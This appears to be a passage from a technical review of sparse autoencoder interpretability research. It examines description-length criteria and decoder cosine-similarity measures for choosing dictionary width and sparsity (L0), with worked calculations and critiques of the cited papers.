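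A dictionary's width may affect the sparsity a model learns less than it affects how many elements the model uses. *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (2022) describes a probabilistic model of natural image patches that used a little more than half of its 256 elements. When the model also learned its firing probability, the average number of active elements (L0) stayed nearly constant across dictionary sizes. This is what we would expect if L0 were a property of the data, at least once the dictionary is large enough.

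### A prior is also a code

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a model given the data is proportional to $P(\text{data} \mid \text{model}) \times P(\text{model})$. Taking $-\log_2$ turns this product into a sum,

$$-\log_2 P(\text{data} \mid \text{model}) - \log_2 P(\text{model}) ,$$

which is the length of a two-part code. The most probable model is therefore the one with the shortest message. For example, a prior under which 50 of 10,000 latents fire on average gives each latent a probability of 0.005, so activating one costs about 7.6 bits.

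Bayesian methods can compare models with different priors by using the model evidence (marginal likelihood). Ramírez and Sapiro object that these methods offer no objective way to make such comparisons, but choosing a code involves as much judgement as choosing a prior.

The same conversion gives a meaning to the penalty weight in a sparse autoencoder's loss. If the reconstruction errors are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension, coding them takes $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2/(2\sigma^2\ln 2)$ bits plus a constant. If each active latent costs $b$ bits, the shortest message minimises

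$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active latents}), \qquad \lambda = 2\sigma^2 b\ln 2 .$$

The weight $\lambda$ is no longer arbitrary once we decide how large an error counts as noise. For images, pixel rounding gives a natural scale for that error. Activations have no such scale, so choosing $\lambda$ means choosing a precision.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, use the link between priors and codes to justify a penalty on the number of elements in use. They minimise

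$$\|X - DR\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|R\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \max_j |r_{ij}| ,$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the coefficient of element $i$ in patch $j$. The last term charges each element once, for its largest coefficient anywhere in the data. An element that reaches a coefficient of 2 in one patch pays the same as one that reaches 2 in a thousand patches. Rare elements are therefore expensive for what they contribute, and training tends to drop them altogether.

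Zhao and colleagues interpret this term as the length of the model, and the other two as the length of the data given the model. But the weight they recommend, $\lambda_2 = 1$, doesn't follow from their derivation, because in the limit they take, their prior rules out coefficients above a threshold instead of adding a penalty proportional to the largest coefficient.

The weights worked well in tests on small image patches. A search over many values found the best $\lambda_1$ at 1.33, against a predicted 1.31, and the best $\lambda_2$ at 1.01. On one data set the typical error was 0.099, compared with 0.112 without the new term, and the method used fewer than a tenth of the available elements. But all the dictionaries had 128 elements, so the tests don't show whether the number in use would settle at one value in larger dictionaries.

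### Features as the simplest factorization

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had no agreed definition of a feature and no reliable way to tell how many to look for, beyond heuristics such as those of Sharkey and colleagues. Their *Circuits Updates — May 2023* suggested that description length might answer both questions if features were defined as "the simplest factorization of the activations".

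They write the activations as $A = SD$, where $S$ holds the sparse coefficients and $D$ is the dictionary. To measure the information in each matrix, they sort its entries into a histogram with 100 bins, count each entry as $-\log_2$ of the fraction of entries in its bin, and add up these bits. A larger dictionary has more entries to encode, but it may allow a sparser $S$ that takes fewer bits.

The researchers tested this on synthetic data, made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. They trained dictionaries of many sizes with many L1 weights, and plotted the reconstruction error against the total information. Dictionaries whose size matched the true number of features had the best combinations of error and information, and they also matched the true feature directions most closely.

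Suppose 64 features explain the data and 3 are active in each vector. Doubling the dictionary from 64 to 128 directions adds roughly 3 bits per vector to record which directions are active, because each extra zero takes a fraction of a bit to encode. It also adds 2,048 numbers to the dictionary, and it saves no bits elsewhere. With too few directions, the code has to activate more of them to reach the same error.

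The researchers asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a lab meeting, and they expected their formula for information to change. They had built their synthetic data with a definite number of features, so the experiment shows that the measure can be used to find such a number, but not that language models have one. They wrote that a similar bounce in real data would be significant evidence for "real features". In the same notes, they said that nothing had yet persuaded them that their factorizations were more than a convenient lens, and they worried that correlated features might be hard to separate.

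The bounce did not become a usable guide for real activations. Bricken and colleagues found that October that total information could favour autoencoders with an L0 in the hundreds. They don't explain why, but the reason may be the number of bits needed to encode the errors. Under a Gaussian code with fine rounding, halving the squared error of their 512-dimensional activations saves half a bit per dimension, or 256 bits per token, which is enough to encode about 25 more active latents at 10 bits each. If the error keeps falling as more latents fire, the shortest message can have many active latents.

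By then Anthropic also described dictionary size differently. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, its summary of the October work, calls the number of features a "knob" for changing the resolution at which we see the model.

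## Which sparse autoencoder gives the shortest description?

In October 2024 Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed using code length to choose among sparse autoencoders with about the same reconstruction error. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, the method picked a sensible dictionary. On a language model, it can favour memorised or mixed latents, depending on how much reconstruction error the trainer allows.

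### A message about activations

Suppose a sender wants to give a friend the activations of a network, and the friend will accept an error of up to $\varepsilon$. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then the values of the active latents for every token. The friend runs the decoder to rebuild the activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues define the description length as the number of bits in this message,

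$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\text{Dec}|_{\text{bits}} ,$$

where $z$ stands for the latent values. The best autoencoder is the one with the smallest $DL$ among those whose error is below $\varepsilon$.

This is a two-part code like the one for image patches, except that the sender doesn't transmit the remaining error, because the friend has agreed to tolerate it. Ayonrinde and colleagues also leave the decoder's bits out of the description length, because the sender transmits the decoder only once, while the number of latent values grows with the amount of text.

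Choosing an autoencoder only for its short descriptions would not lead to one that people can read. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026), which is about splitting a language model between machines, reports a learned compressor for activations of GPT-2 Small that was not designed for people to interpret. It uses 150 bits per token, against 12,288 uncompressed, with no loss in how well the model predicts text.

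Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition called independent additivity, which requires the explanation of several latents together to be the sum of the explanations of each one alone. Without it, a reader would have to learn how latents interact, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs. A linear decoder meets the condition because each latent adds its own direction to the output. A decoder whose latents form trees, where a latent can fire only if its parent does, also meets it, but a general nonlinear decoder does not.

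The condition also determines how to count bits. If a reader understands each latent separately, the sender should code each one separately too, so the description length is the sum of the latents' individual entropies:

$$DL(z) = \sum_i H(p^i), \qquad H(p^i) = -\sum_\alpha p^i_\alpha \log_2 p^i_\alpha .$$

Here $p^i_\alpha$ is the fraction of tokens on which latent $i$ takes the rounded value $\alpha$, which can be zero. A latent that never fires adds nothing to the description length.

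### The GPT-2 example

A simpler formula gives an approximate upper limit without the full distributions:

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) .$$

Each active latent takes $\log_2 D$ bits to identify, where $D$ is the number of latents, and $B$ bits to record its strength. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this calculation, with $B = 7$, to compare a public autoencoder for GPT-2 Small with two extremes.

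| What the sender transmits | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 65 active latents out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.61) | 1,405 |
| The activation itself | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row because it multiplies 1,999 by 7, while the formula adds 7. A reader who could not reproduce the number asked about it on the forum where Ayonrinde and colleagues had also posted the work, and they confirmed that they had multiplied. They granted that one might not want to give such latents a strength at all, and pointed out that even 1,999 bits is more than 1,405.

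The autoencoder still has the shortest message in the table. But with the corrected figure, the extremely sparse code has a much shorter message than the dense one, and two other features of the comparison matter more than the error.

First, the paper describes its sparse extreme as a dictionary with one latent for each activation in the data set, but it calculates the size by counting every possible 128-token text. For a data set of a billion tokens, 30 bits are enough to identify an activation, or 37 with its strength. By the formula, this memorising dictionary gives a far shorter description than the autoencoder. But if the description had to include the dictionary, each latent would add 5,376 bits and be used for only one token. The dictionary would also reconstruct new text badly, so it would fail an error limit measured on data outside the training set.

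The second is that the autoencoder's message loses information. It explains 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two messages are exact apart from rounding. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this is slightly unfair. By a standard result for Gaussian data, an ideal code that leaves 7% of the variance unexplained needs at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1/0.07) \approx 1.92$ bits per number, or about 1,470 bits for 768 numbers. It needs fewer if the variance is concentrated in some directions, as it usually is. A better code also shortens the autoencoder's message, to at most about 1,110 bits when each latent has its own entropy code. At equal error, the autoencoder's advantage over a dense message is therefore much smaller than the table suggests, and it might not exist.

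### Choosing by the shortest message

The selection procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest acceptable error. It can apply to the reconstruction error or to the loss in the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
2. Train a set of autoencoders, with different widths and L0 values, that all meet the tolerance.
3. Round the latent values more and more coarsely until the extra error becomes too large, which gives the precision they need.
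4. Compute each autoencoder's description length from its rounded values.
5. Choose the autoencoder with the shortest description.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders, usually for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and kept to a reconstruction error of 0.0150. Rounding the value of each active latent to about 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as the error varied between autoencoders.

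The description was shortest at a moderate L0. With a narrow dictionary and a high L0, its length grew in proportion to L0, because most of the bits encoded the strengths of the active latents. These latents were small fragments of digits or, at the highest L0, dense patterns that covered the image. With a wide dictionary and a low L0, most of the bits encoded which latents were active, and the latents looked like whole digits from the data set. Where the description was shortest, the latents were longer strokes that several digits could share.

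This result improves on the corresponding one in Anthropic's May 2023 notes by using real data. Strokes are also plausible components of digits. But there is no list of true features to compare them with, and the researchers judged the latents by looking at a sample. The inputs were images, so the experiment doesn't show what the method would choose for a network's activations.

The memorising autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had to stop their training early to prevent overfitting, which made the latents noisy. The comparison also leaves out the bits needed to describe the decoder, which are not negligible on a data set this small. At 5 bits per entry, a dictionary of 1,000 latents for images of 784 pixels adds about 65 bits to each of the 60,000 training images. Including these bits would move the minimum towards narrower dictionaries.

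### What the formula favours in a wide dictionary

For a language model, choosing by the formula can lead to very wide dictionaries. In the GPT-2 example, each active latent takes 21.6 bits. Doubling the dictionary size raises this to 22.6, so the wider dictionary gives a shorter description if it reaches the same error with an L0 of 62 instead of 65.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 autoencoders can be used to estimate the result of this comparison. The table shows the L0 that the formula predicts is needed for an error of 0.30 at three widths, and the resulting description length with $B = 7$.

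| Dictionary size | L0 needed | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | about 272 | about 6,500 |
| 1 million | about 83 | about 2,200 |
| 16.8 million | 32 | about 990 |

The widest dictionary gives the shortest description by a large margin, and description length falls throughout this range. The first row is the least certain, since the fit holds only for small L0. Including the bits needed to describe the decoder wouldn't change the order. If the activation had 5,000 entries, the largest dictionary's decoder would add about 60 bits per token when spread over 10 billion tokens. So for a model of this size, description length may favour the same choice as reconstruction error, the largest dictionary that the budget allows. The minimum on MNIST appeared because a few thousand latents were enough to start memorising the data.

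### When splitting saves bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that description length can limit undesirable feature splitting. They call splitting desirable when it introduces a concept the dictionary did not represent well, and undesirable when it only recombines directions the dictionary already has. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, found dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts.

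Their example has two features, $A$ and $B$, that are each either present at a fixed strength or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. The other has three latents, for "$A$ only", "$B$ only" and "both", so at most one fires at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the second has a lower average L0 because it uses one latent instead of two when both features are present.

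Suppose two features are each present in 10% of inputs. Encoding whether a latent fires takes $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that it fires. A dictionary with one latent per feature therefore takes $2 \times H(0.1) = 0.938$ bits. A dictionary with three latents could instead have one for each feature alone and one for both together. If the features are independent, they occur together in 1% of inputs, and the three-latent dictionary takes $2 \times H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954$ bits. If they occur together in 8% of inputs, it takes $2 \times H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.685$ bits.

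| | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents | Bits, ideal joint code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| Together in 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

With independent features, L0 favours splitting and description length does not. With strongly related features, both favour it.

The last column shows where the preference comes from. An ideal joint code gives one codeword to each of the four possible inputs (neither feature, $A$ only, $B$ only, both). Both dictionaries identify the same four inputs, so the joint code has the same length for each. Their description lengths differ only because the sender codes each latent separately and so can't use what one latent reveals about another. The extra bits beyond the joint code measure how strongly a dictionary's latents depend on one another.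 In this example, the criterion therefore favors latents that fire independently when reconstruction is equal.

That preference is reasonable if independent latents are easier to understand one at a time, but it does not recover features that are related in the data. In the example, the three-latent dictionary gives the shorter description once the features occur together in about 2.5% of inputs, compared with 1% by chance. For rarer features, the threshold is about 2.7 times the chance rate. Many related concepts in language probably occur together much more often than that, so the criterion would often favour a separate latent for the combination.

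Splitting is less attractive if the strengths of $A$ and $B$ vary independently, because a single latent for "both" can't reconstruct them exactly. The simpler formula, however, hardly penalises splitting. Adding one latent to a dictionary of 25,000 lengthens the description by about 0.004 bits per token at an L0 of 65, while each use of the combined latent saves at least 14.6 bits. The extra latent shortens the description overall if the pair occurs together on more than about 0.03% of tokens, and the independent features in the example do so on 1%. A trainer who uses the formula instead of the entropies can therefore reach the opposite decision.

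Ayonrinde and colleagues also mention that, if the width is fixed, a latent for a combination takes the place of a latent for something new. The new latent would lower the error, and the combination would shorten the message, so the better choice depends on how the trainer weighs error against length.

### Animals and birds

All birds are animals, so a "bird" feature implies an "animal" feature, and absorption tends to leave a conventional autoencoder with one latent for birds and another for all other animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with a tree, where the sender first transmits whether "animal" is active and then, only if it is, whether the animal is a bird. The costs are

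$$DL_{\text{separate}} = H(p_A - p_B) + H(p_B), \qquad DL_{\text{tree}} = H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_{B|A}) .$$

The tree always takes fewer bits, although it has the higher L0. The paper gives the tree's L0 as $p_A + p_{B|A}$, but this should be $p_A + p_B$. The "bird" latent fires on a fraction $p_B$ of all inputs, while $p_{B|A}$ is the fraction of animals that are birds. If 10% of inputs contain animals and 2% contain birds, the correct L0 is 0.12, but the paper's expression gives 0.30.

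| Dictionary and code | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "other animal", coded separately | 0.10 | 0.544 |
| "Animal" and "bird", coded separately | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| "Animal" and "bird", coded as a tree | 0.12 | 0.541 |

The second row shows an ordinary autoencoder whose dictionary matches the features. It has the longest description, so a trainer who used the standard formula would choose the absorbing dictionary. The tree gives the matching dictionary the shortest description, but by only 0.0024 bits. That saving disappears if sending the strength of the "bird" latent takes more than about 0.12 bits each time it fires. The saving is larger for common features. If half of all inputs contained an animal and half of those animals were birds, the description would take 1.5 bits with the tree and 1.62 with the absorbing dictionary.

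Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the encoder and decoder need the same tree structure to use the shorter code, so the hierarchy has to come from the design or from training. A hierarchy can then lower the bit count, but an ordinary sweep over width and L0 would not find one.

### The tolerance and the precision

The trainer's first and most important choice is the tolerance. A loose tolerance requires few latents, and the dictionary that gives the shortest message can change when the tolerance is stricter. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that for some tolerances and data sets the method can't rule out a memorising dictionary. When a reader asked whether one autoencoder might be better at a low number of bits and another at a high number, they replied that they expected this with a fixed precision but had not tested it rigorously. They also said that their instinct, which they called possibly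 controversial, was to look for a single autoencoder with the right properties instead of a suite at different resolutions.

The precision used to store latent strengths can also change which autoencoder gives the shorter description. Take two autoencoders with the same error, one with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60, and the other with 262,144 latents and an L0 of 50. With 7 bits per strength, their descriptions take 60 × 21 = 1,260 and 50 × 25 = 1,250 bits, so the wider autoencoder gives the shorter one. With 4 bits, the lengths are 1,080 and 1,100 bits, and the narrower autoencoder's is shorter. The third step of the procedure fixes the precision, but it requires another tolerance, for how much extra error the rounding may cause.

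Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also object that the procedure can't be used to choose L0 for a given width, because it compares autoencoders with nearly equal error. Changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error, so usually only one value of L0 gives the required error. The error tolerance therefore determines L0, and description length is used only to choose between widths. For this reason, they consider the method difficult to use in practice.

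Description length can select the wrong dictionary in their own synthetic data. In the model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had mixed latents and an error of 2.73. The correct dictionary needs an L0 of about 7.6 to match that error, because each feature it omits adds about 0.8. With 50 latents and 7 bits per strength, the mixed dictionary takes about 63 bits per input and the correct one about 96, so description length selects the mixed dictionary if the trainer sets the error tolerance at 2.73. A tolerance close to zero would rule out the mixed dictionary, but only because the synthetic data have no noise. The error of a language model's autoencoder never gets close to zero at a useful L0.

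### Short messages favour mixed latents

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show that this is a general problem. They use the same sender-and-receiver picture, in which L0 is the length of the message and the decoder isn't counted because both sides already have it. They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which measures how far the latents' directions are from those of single features.

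Their main results assume perpendicular features of strength 1, no biases, and latents whose directions are plain sums of features. For a dictionary in which every latent stands for one feature, they prove that

$$\text{error} + L_0 = \text{average number of features present} .$$

In an unmixed dictionary, where each latent represents one feature, an active latent removes only one feature's worth of error. A mixed latent for two features that occur together removes twice as much when it fires. If the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error at some L0 has mixed latents, any unmixed dictionary that reconstructs at least as well must have a higher L0.

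Suppose there are three features but only two latents, and both latents may fire. The autoencoder can either give $f_1$ and $f_2$ a shared latent or drop one of them. Rearranging the researchers' inequality shows that sharing is better than dropping $f_1$ if the two features occur together more often than $f_2$ occurs without $f_1$. By symmetry, sharing is better than dropping $f_2$ if they occur together more often than $f_1$ occurs without $f_2$.

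Mencattini and colleagues stress that the condition depends on how often features occur together, not on whether they are correlated. They give one example in which uncorrelated features mix and another in which strongly correlated features do not. The first example differs from the experiments in which uncorrelated features did not mix, probably because those autoencoders had a decoder bias, which the new analysis sets to zero.

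It is less clear whether real autoencoders with short messages have worse latents. Mencattini and colleagues compared pairs of public autoencoders for a Gemma model in which the first had an L0 and an error no higher than the second's. By their theory, the first should be more mixed because it is held to tighter limits. Among the TopK autoencoders, a test in which a language model explains each latent gave the opposite order in 89% of the pairs. Sparse probing gave the opposite order in 35%, where a random score would give 50%.

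They conclude that the first test is a poor measure of mixing. But the theorem compares the best possible autoencoders under each set of limits. In an actual pair of autoencoders, the one worse on both counts may have a less suitable width or worse training, and its latents could be worse too. The result could also mean that short descriptions are only weakly linked to latents that are easy to explain.

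### The cost of the dictionary

Leaving the decoder out of the description length is a reasonable approximation for an ordinary dictionary and a large amount of text. In the GPT-2 example, the 25,000 directions take 134 million bits at 7 bits per entry, which is 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. The decoder can still matter for an individual latent. A latent's direction takes 5,376 bits, and the latent saves about 21.6 bits each time it reduces the number of active latents by one, so it has to do this on about 250 tokens before it shortens the total description. A formula that leaves out the decoder will accept latents that are almost never useful.

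Dictionary learning outside interpretability does sometimes include such a penalty. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) uses the same kind as Zhao and colleagues, and also interprets it as a penalty for adding elements to the model.

Bits may also not measure what makes an explanation simple for a person. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes minimum description length as a general criterion for explanations of networks, but acknowledges that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing ability. A latent for a chemical term is a short explanation for someone who knows chemistry, but the formula assigns it the same number of bits as any other latent. Under the paper's proposal, the user must still set a tolerance for how unfaithful an explanation can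 be.

### Later uses

The closest later application is to a vision model. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Pearce and Sharkey, studied DINOv3, which turns each image patch into an activation of 768 numbers. They replaced single latents with blocks of several directions that switch on together, so that one block can represent a curved concept such as the orientation of an edge. They used description length to compare these blocks with ordinary latents and to find a good block size.

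Their formula has four parts:

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(\text{code}) + L(\text{residual}) + \frac{1}{N}L(\text{dictionary}) .$$

The first part identifies the $k$ active blocks among $G$, the second gives the position within each block, the third encodes the remaining error to a chosen precision, and the last is the bits needed to store the dictionary, divided by the $N$ patches. This answers two of the objections. Autoencoders with different errors become comparable, because a larger error takes more bits to correct, and the dictionary now adds to the total. With 32,768 blocks of three directions and 100 million patches, it adds about 10 bits per patch.

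The researchers also replaced the arbitrary tolerance with a measured one, which depends on the task. They rounded the activations more and more coarsely and measured how much performance fell on three tasks. Image classification and segmentation worked almost as well with 20% of the variance removed, but depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy.

Fel and colleagues trained 288 configurations with different block sizes, widths and numbers of active blocks. At the 20% tolerance, when the directions inside each block were perpendicular, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest description, and the best size fell slightly as the dictionary grew. Without that restriction, the best size was one to three directions, so ordinary single latents were sometimes competitive.

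Much of the saving comes from identifying blocks instead of individual latents. Saying which 8 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 81 bits. If each block had three directions, naming the 24 active directions individually among 12,288 would take about 247 bits. As with the tree of animals and birds, the code is shorter because it uses the knowledge that certain latents fire together.

The same formula could compare widths and L0 values, but Fel and colleagues used it to compare block sizes. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) also counts bits, but to measure how much data two AI agents would exchange. It multiplies the number of active latents by the bits needed for each one's index and value. Its dictionary has 4,096 latents, so an index takes 12 bits.

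There seems to be no published work from 2025 or 2026 that uses description length to choose the width or L0 of a language model's autoencoder. The compute required may be part of the reason, since the procedure involves training a set of autoencoders at every width, each tuned to the same error, and keeping only one. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledged that such a sweep could take a lot of compute, and suggested adding the entropy of the latents to the training loss so that a single run could minimise description length directly.

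## Can the right L0 be read off the trained decoder?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that uses only the decoder directions of a trained autoencoder, so it doesn't require an error tolerance, as choosing L0 by description length does. If a wrong L0 makes many latents pick up parts of the same features, their directions should become more alike. One could then train autoencoders at several L0 values and keep the one whose directions are least alike.

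Reading L0 off the trained decoder finds the true value on synthetic data. On language models, it gives fairly good evidence against very low values of L0, but it often can't distinguish the best value from higher ones.

### Why mixed latents point in similar directions

The measure is the decoder pairwise cosine similarity, or $c_{\text{dec}}$, which is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of latent directions:

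$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right| .$$

Here $h$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The cosine is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. Taking the absolute value keeps positive and negative cosines from cancelling.

To justify the measure, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare two dictionaries of the same size. In one, each latent points exactly along its own feature $f_i$. In the other, the latents also contain some of a common feature $g$:

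$$d_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\, f_i + \gamma_i\, g .$$

All the features are perpendicular and have length one, so the unmixed dictionary has a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of 0. In the mixed dictionary, the cosine between $d_i$ and $d_j$ is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, since all the other terms are zero. Two latents that both contain $g$ with $\gamma = 0.2$ therefore have a cosine of 0.04. If one contains +0.2 and the other −0.2, the cosine is −0.04, which contributes equally to $c_{\text{dec}}$. So $c_{\text{dec}}$ is above zero whenever two latents both contain some of $g$.

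L0 does not appear in this proof. It also assumes $h$ latents for $h+1$ features, so $g$ has no latent of its own, which causes hedging in a narrow dictionary. A high $c_{\text{dec}}$ could therefore come from too few latents as well as from too low an L0. The link to L0 depends on the earlier results about mixing at low L0.

An L0 that is too high should also raise the measure. In the earlier example of a degenerate dictionary, the latent for $f_1$ points along $f_1 - 0.5f_2$, and its cosine with the latent for $f_2$ is −0.45.

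### How much mixing would be visible?

The proof assumes perpendicular features, but the activations of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so at most 2,304 features can be mutually perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso respond that the cosines between unrelated directions vary around zero with a variance of about $1/d$, where $d$ is the dimension, and that systematic mixing typically outweighs this noise.

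That depends on how much the latents mix. For random directions, the average absolute cosine is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or 0.017 in 2,304 dimensions. The table shows the $c_{\text{dec}}$ that results from adding a common feature $g$ to random directions.

| $\gamma$ in each affected latent | All latents affected | One latent in ten affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0166 | 0.0166 |
| 0.1 | 0.0185 | 0.0166 |
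| 0.2 | 0.0404 | 0.0169 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0174 |

If every latent contains $g$ with $\gamma = 0.1$, the measure rises by only 11%, which is hard to interpret because nobody knows the exact baseline for a real model. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the measure more than doubles.

If only one latent in ten contains $g$, both latents contain it in just 1% of pairs, and even $\gamma = 0.3$ raises the average by only about 4%. The measure therefore responds mainly to common features that leak into a large part of the dictionary. A bit of "Harry Potter" in the "French poetry" latent and a few others would barely change it. The theory predicts widespread mixing when L0 is far too low, so a sweep should detect that case best.

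### Results on synthetic data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculated $c_{\text{dec}}$ for BatchTopK autoencoders trained on their 50-feature data, with five training runs at each L0. It was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and the minimum stayed there when they let the features overlap slightly, as features do in superposition.

These data suit the measure well. The features are perpendicular or nearly so, and each has a latent available, so the correct dictionary has a $c_{\text{dec}}$ at or near the lowest possible value. A harder test would use a more crowded space, such as the benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A typical feature in that benchmark has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. If the directions are otherwise random, the correct dictionary would have a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of about 0.03, and the test would be whether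 a wrong L0 raises that value noticeably.

### The measure in the first version of the paper

The first version of *Sparse but Wrong* used a different measure based on the same idea, the $n$th decoder projection. It subtracts the decoder bias from a batch of $b$ activations, projects each activation onto every latent's direction, sorts all the results from largest to smallest, and takes the value at position $n \times b$. The trainer picks an $n$ well above any plausible L0, so that in a good dictionary this value is close to zero because it comes from a latent whose feature is absent.

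Suppose there are four perpendicular features and a batch of two activations, $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_3$. With a correct dictionary, the eight projections are three ones and five zeros. For $n = 2$ the measure is the fourth largest projection, which is 0. If the latents for $f_3$ and $f_4$ each contain some $f_1$ with $\gamma = 0.3$, the sorted projections begin 1, 1, 0.95, 0.3, and the measure is 0.3.

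On the 50-feature data, this measure was also lowest at an L0 of 11 for both $n = 12$ and $n = 18$, but the shape of the curve depended on $n$. For the language models, an $n$ of about half the dictionary size worked best. Using $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't require choosing $n or collecting activations. A later version of the paper presented $c_{\text{dec}}$ as an alternative, with no strong reason to prefer either measure, and the version published at ICML relies on $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the published abstract, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it only as a "proxy metric that can help guide the search" for the correct L0.

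### Sweeps on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents at a range of L0 values on layers 5, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens from the Pile.

Both measures were high at low L0, fell steeply as L0 increased, and then levelled off at a bend that the researchers call the elbow. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the elbow was near an L0 of 200, and the projection measure was lowest between 200 and 250 for every $n$ they tried. They take 200 to 250 as the correct range for that layer, which is about a tenth of the number of dimensions in the activation.

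The curves were less consistent above the elbow. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the projection measure had no clear minimum there at any $n$. In the Llama model, a sharp minimum appeared only once $n$ reached about 14,000. The elbow stayed in roughly the same place in each sweep. These plots are therefore more reliable for setting a lower limit on L0 than for finding its best value. This fits the synthetic results, where too high an L0 allowed wrong dictionaries without favouring them.

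To check the measure, the researchers compared it with sparse probing, using classifiers limited to one latent or 16. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at roughly the L0 where probing with 16 latents worked best. In layer 12, it matched the one-latent results better, while the projection measure matched the 16-latent results better. The researchers don't know whether this difference is meaningful.

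The agreement is encouraging, because probing uses labelled concepts and the decoder measures do not. But with two measures and two kinds of probe, at least one of the four pairings is likely to agree well. Probing may also penalise a high L0 too little. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) finds on synthetic data that probing agrees better with a ground-truth score that barely changes with L0 than with one that clearly changes.

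In the first-letter experiments described earlier, which used the same model, latents were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 100, at most half the estimate for layer 12. Those experiments measured only one kind of concept, but if each layer and width had one correct L0, different tests of latent quality should agree on it more closely.

### Too low and too high at the same time

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. On synthetic data, JumpReLU kept L0 near the true value over a wide range of penalty weights, and the projection measure was lowest at the true L0 and slightly above it. On Gemma 2 2B, the projection measure had its elbow at about the same L0 for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, although for JumpReLU the elbow was a clear minimum only when $n$ was about 16,000. However, $c_{\text{dec}}$ reached its minimum at a slightly lower L0 for BatchTopK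 than for JumpReLU.

If the correct L0 depended only on the data, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders should have the same minimum. One proposed explanation for the difference is that a trained BatchTopK autoencoder uses one threshold for all its latents, whereas JumpReLU learns one for each.

As an invented example, suppose feature $A$ has a strength of about 10 when present, and interference from other features gives its latent readings of up to 3 when it is absent. For feature $B$, the strength is about 2 and the interference readings are at most 0.5. The table shows what happens when both latents share one threshold.

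| Shared threshold | Latent for $A$ | Latent for $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | correct | never fires |
| 2.5 | sometimes fires when $A$ is absent | misses most occurrences of $B$ |
| 1 | often fires when $A$ is absent | correct |

Lowering the threshold raises L0, so each row corresponds to a different L0. At a threshold of 2.5, L0 is too high for $A$ and too low for $B$. No shared threshold is right for both, but JumpReLU can use 4 for $A$ and 1 for $B$.

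BatchTopK can partly compensate through its encoder. If it doubles the encoder weights for $A$ and subtracts 10, a reading of 10 stays at 10, while a reading of 3 from interference becomes −4 and no longer activates the latent. But a true strength of 9 becomes 8, and 11 becomes 12, which makes the reconstruction less accurate.

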